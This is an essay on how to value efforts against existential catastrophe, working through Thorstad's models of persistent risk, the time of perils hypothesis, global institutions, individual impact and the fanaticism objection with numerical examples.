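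A pessimist can believe that most futures are hopeless and still work mainly on the ones that aren't. As an invented example, suppose the world is in one of three situations and a project could double the odds of survival in just one of them.

| Situation | Chance of being in it | Chance of survival there | Overall survival added by doubling the odds there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopeless | 94% | 0.1% | 0.09 points |
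| Finely balanced | 5% | 50% | 0.83 points |
| Fairly safe | 1% | 95% | 0.02 points |

The overall chance of survival is about 3.5 per cent. A project aimed at the finely balanced situation does almost nine times as much good as one aimed at the hopeless situation, although the hopeless one is 19 times as likely. Someone who averaged log odds would wrongly favour the project aimed at the hopeless situation, because a bit of log odds counts the same in every situation and the hopeless one is much more likely.

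The person still believes the situation is 94 per cent likely to be hopeless, so this differs from assuming something convenient. She should also check that her project would do no harm if the situation is hopeless. Greenblatt reasons similarly when he recommends focusing on cases where AI companies make some effort on safety, without assuming that governments will come to the rescue.

People can also improve the future that survivors would have. *Focusing on flourishing even when survival is unlikely* points out that this can be worth doing even if survival is far better than extinction. The expected value of the future is roughly the chance of survival multiplied by how good the future would be if people survive. The philosopher Will MacAskill made a similar argument in *Better Futures* in 2025.

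If the chance of survival is 1 per cent, doubling the value of the surviving future is worth as much as raising the chance to 2 per cent. This gives even a severe pessimist a reason to care about safeguards against permanent tyranny.

### What if the danger never ends?

Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* that survival can be much less valuable if a high risk persists. People often assume that the higher the risk, the more important it is to reduce it, according to Vanderbilt University's article on Thorstad, *Vanderbilt philosopher says optimism about existential risk is central to reducing it* (2023).

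He starts with a simple model that he takes from Ord. Each century of human existence has the same value, *v*, and every century has the same risk of extinction, *r*. Humanity gets a century's value only if it survives that century. The expected value of the whole future is then:

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r) / r

At a risk of 20 per cent per century, the future is worth 4 centuries. At 0.1 per cent, it is worth 999.

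Suppose somebody reduces the risk by a fraction *f*, in this century only. This raises the chance of getting through the century by *f* × *r*, and getting through is worth *v*/*r*, counting this century and everything after it. Multiplying the two gives *fv*, so the level of risk cancels out. Halving this century's risk is therefore worth half a century's value, whether the risk is 20 per cent or 2 per cent.

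Pessimism weakens the case for effort even more if we compare reductions of the same number of percentage points. Lowering this century's risk by one point is worth 0.05 centuries if the risk is normally 20 per cent per century, but half a century if it is normally 2 per cent, because a civilisation that survives this century is likely to end sooner when later centuries are more dangerous.

Thorstad considers whether a growing civilization would change this. If the value of each century grows in proportion to the number of centuries that have passed, cutting this century's 20 per cent risk by a tenth is worth half of the present century. If value grows with the square of that number, the same cut is worth 4.5 present centuries, but a one-tenth cut to a 0.2 per cent risk is worth almost 50,000. Growth makes survival more valuable, but it strengthens the case for reducing risk far more for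 optimists about risk than for pessimists.

Preventing catastrophe can still be important if these results are correct. Reducing the chance that everybody dies this century by one percentage point would save, on average, 80 million of the 8 billion people alive today. Most people would think that worth a great deal of effort even if humanity had no long future. Thorstad argues against the stronger claim that reducing existential risk has astronomical value, far beyond that of reducing poverty or disease.

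### The time of perils

One reply to Thorstad is that the danger is temporary, a view known as the time of perils hypothesis. If risk is high for a few centuries and then falls very low, people who survive that period will probably have an enormous future. The idea goes back at least to the astronomer Carl Sagan, who imagined that some civilizations learn to limit their technology while others destroy themselves.

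Thorstad compares two people who each have a 20 per cent chance of dying each day. The first faces this danger for a weekend and can expect a long, happy life if she survives, so she should spend heavily on staying alive. The second faces it for a year. His chance of surviving is practically zero whatever he does today, so he may do better to enjoy the time he has.

Thorstad calculates the value, in centuries, of cutting this century's risk by a tenth when that risk is 20 per cent. The value depends heavily on how long the danger lasts and the level of risk afterwards.

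| Risk per century after the danger | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

When the present risk is very high, the danger must end even sooner for reducing that risk to be worth much. Suppose the risk later falls to 0.1 per cent per century. If the danger lasts only for this century, raising this century's chance of survival by one percentage point adds about 10 expected centuries, whether the present risk is 20 or 90 per cent. If the danger lasts two centuries, the same increase adds about 8 expected centuries at a risk of 20 per cent, but only 1 at 90 per cent.

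Thorstad thinks the usual reasons for expecting the risk to fall are weak. Sagan and Ord hope humanity will become wiser, but Thorstad says they do not explain how this would happen quickly enough or reduce the risk so much. He calls Aschenbrenner's early version of the growth model one of the best arguments, but objects that it attributes danger to consumption, while most pessimists worry about new technology. Safety research can itself produce dangerous technology. For example, a system that deflects asteroids away from Earth could also deflect one towards it.

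Strong global institutions are one thing that could make the hypothesis true, by ending the rivalry between states, which is a more specific mechanism than wisdom. Jebari and Adler cite Sagan's view that an asteroid deflection system would increase the risk unless global institutions could make countries trust one another. With such institutions, the system might provide useful protection.

Thorstad is sceptical that institutions founded today, or their successors, could still be reducing the risk millions of years from now. They would be valuable even if they fell well short of that. If they permanently cut the risk from 20 to 2 per cent per century, his simple model makes them worth 45 centuries. But they would have to last. If they cut the risk to 0.1 per cent but had a 5 per cent chance each century of collapsing for good, returning the risk to 20 per cent, the future under them would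 be worth about 24 centuries, compared with 999 if they never collapsed.

The institutions would also have to keep reducing the risk, because holding it at a low level would not be enough to secure a future without limit. One hope is that they would need to last only until people developed better defences or settled places that no single disaster could reach. Temporary institutions would also carry less danger of lock-in, since a permanent authority has more time to become a tyranny.

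The hypothesis may not need to be probable. Thorstad quotes a critic in Reflective Altruism's *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)* who says that even a 1 per cent chance of extremely high stakes makes the stakes high on average. The strength of this reply depends on how safe the later world might be. If the danger lasts two centuries and the later risk is 0.01 per cent per century, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 160 centuries, so a 1 per cent chance of that is worth only 1.6. If the later risk were one in a million per century, a 1 per cent chance would be worth about 160.

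### Can one person affect global institutions?

Nobody can create a world authority alone, and most people who campaign for one will probably never see one. But institutions change when many people work on them, so one person's effect depends on how much the whole group achieves.

In the earlier case, survival needs both adequate institutions and a technical solution. If 10,000 people could together raise the chance of adequate institutions from 5 to 15 per cent, they would add two percentage points to the chance of survival. Divided equally, that is 2 in a million per person. With 8 billion lives at stake, each person would save 16,000 lives on average, without counting future generations.

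That figure is much too simple. Some of the 10,000 would achieve nothing, some would do work others would have done anyway, and a few would do harm by supporting a bad treaty or alienating a government. An extra person may also achieve less than the average. Still, if the estimate were a hundred times too high, each person would save 160 lives on average. The bigger worry is that the group's overall effect might be negative, and dividing that effect into individual shares can't correct for this.

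Small groups have sometimes had an unusually large influence. Berg and his colleagues did with their pause on DNA experiments, and Szilard and Einstein did, with less fortunate results, with their letter to Roosevelt.

One promising form of preparation is to have a workable plan ready before politicians want it. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a crisis makes governments willing to act. If they have a good draft and trained inspectors, their chance of creating adequate institutions is 40 per cent, compared with 10 per cent if they have to improvise. The preparation then adds three percentage points to the chance of adequate institutions. If survival also requires a technical solution that has a 20 per cent chance of success, the preparation adds 0.6 percentage points to the chance of survival. It would seem useless until the crisis came, and there is a 90 per cent chance that no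 such crisis would come.

### Small chances and fanaticism

The remaining objection is that working on such poor odds is fanatical. In decision theory, fanaticism is the view that any chance of a gain, however tiny, is better than a certain, modest good if the gain is large enough. A fanatic would give up the certainty of saving a thousand lives for a one in a trillion trillion chance of saving a large enough number of others.

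Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, sets out the argument that even a tiny reduction in existential risk could have very high expected value because so much is at stake. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog, quoted by Thorstad, starts from a 0.01 per cent chance that the future could contain 10⁵² happy people. Reducing the risk of extinction by one part in 10²⁰ would then create 10²⁸ extra lives on average. But nobody could know whether an action had reduced the risk by that much or increased it by the same amount.

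*Deontological decision theory* (Barrington, 2022) argues that the obvious remedy, ignoring any chance below some threshold such as one in a million, has serious drawbacks. The decision can depend on how people describe the danger. If ten laboratories each have a one-in-two-million chance of releasing a deadly pathogen, someone who considers them separately would ignore all ten, but someone who considers them together would see a risk of about five in a million and act. Below the threshold, it also makes no difference whether a risk is one in two million or one in two billion, or whether it threatens one person or everyone. And leaving out a possibility changes the expected value of every action it bears on, which can lead to implausible advice.

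A small chance of survival is different from a small chance that one's own effort matters. Suppose survival has a 1 per cent chance, and a government programme would raise it to 3 per cent. The programme has a one-in-fifty chance of making the difference between survival and catastrophe, so supporting it is no more fanatical than fitting sprinklers in a building that will probably never burn. If survival instead has a 99 per cent chance, and a donation would raise it by one part in a billion billion, the case for donating depends entirely on a minute probability.

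| | Effort has a fair chance of mattering | Effort has a minute chance of mattering |
|---|---|---|
| Survival is unlikely | A programme that raises the chance from 1 to 3 per cent | One person's small share of a doubtful campaign |
| Survival is likely | A programme that raises the chance from 90 to 95 per cent | A donation that changes the risk by one part in a billion billion |

People who work on global institutions usually have a small chance of making the difference, as voters do in a national election. In the earlier example, that chance was 2 in a million, which is above a cutoff of one in a million for ignoring small chances. The expected benefit was also large even without counting a vast future.

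It may be better to judge efforts by their combined chance of success than one by one. A contributor to *Rethinking expected value*, an online discussion, suggested that many separate attempts to reduce existential risk might together be reliable even if each was a long shot. The reply was that people would still need a way to compare a collection of speculative projects with smaller, more certain good works. Having many projects also helps only if they do not all depend on the same mistake. For example, a thousand campaigns for a treaty that no government could verify would all fail for the same reason.
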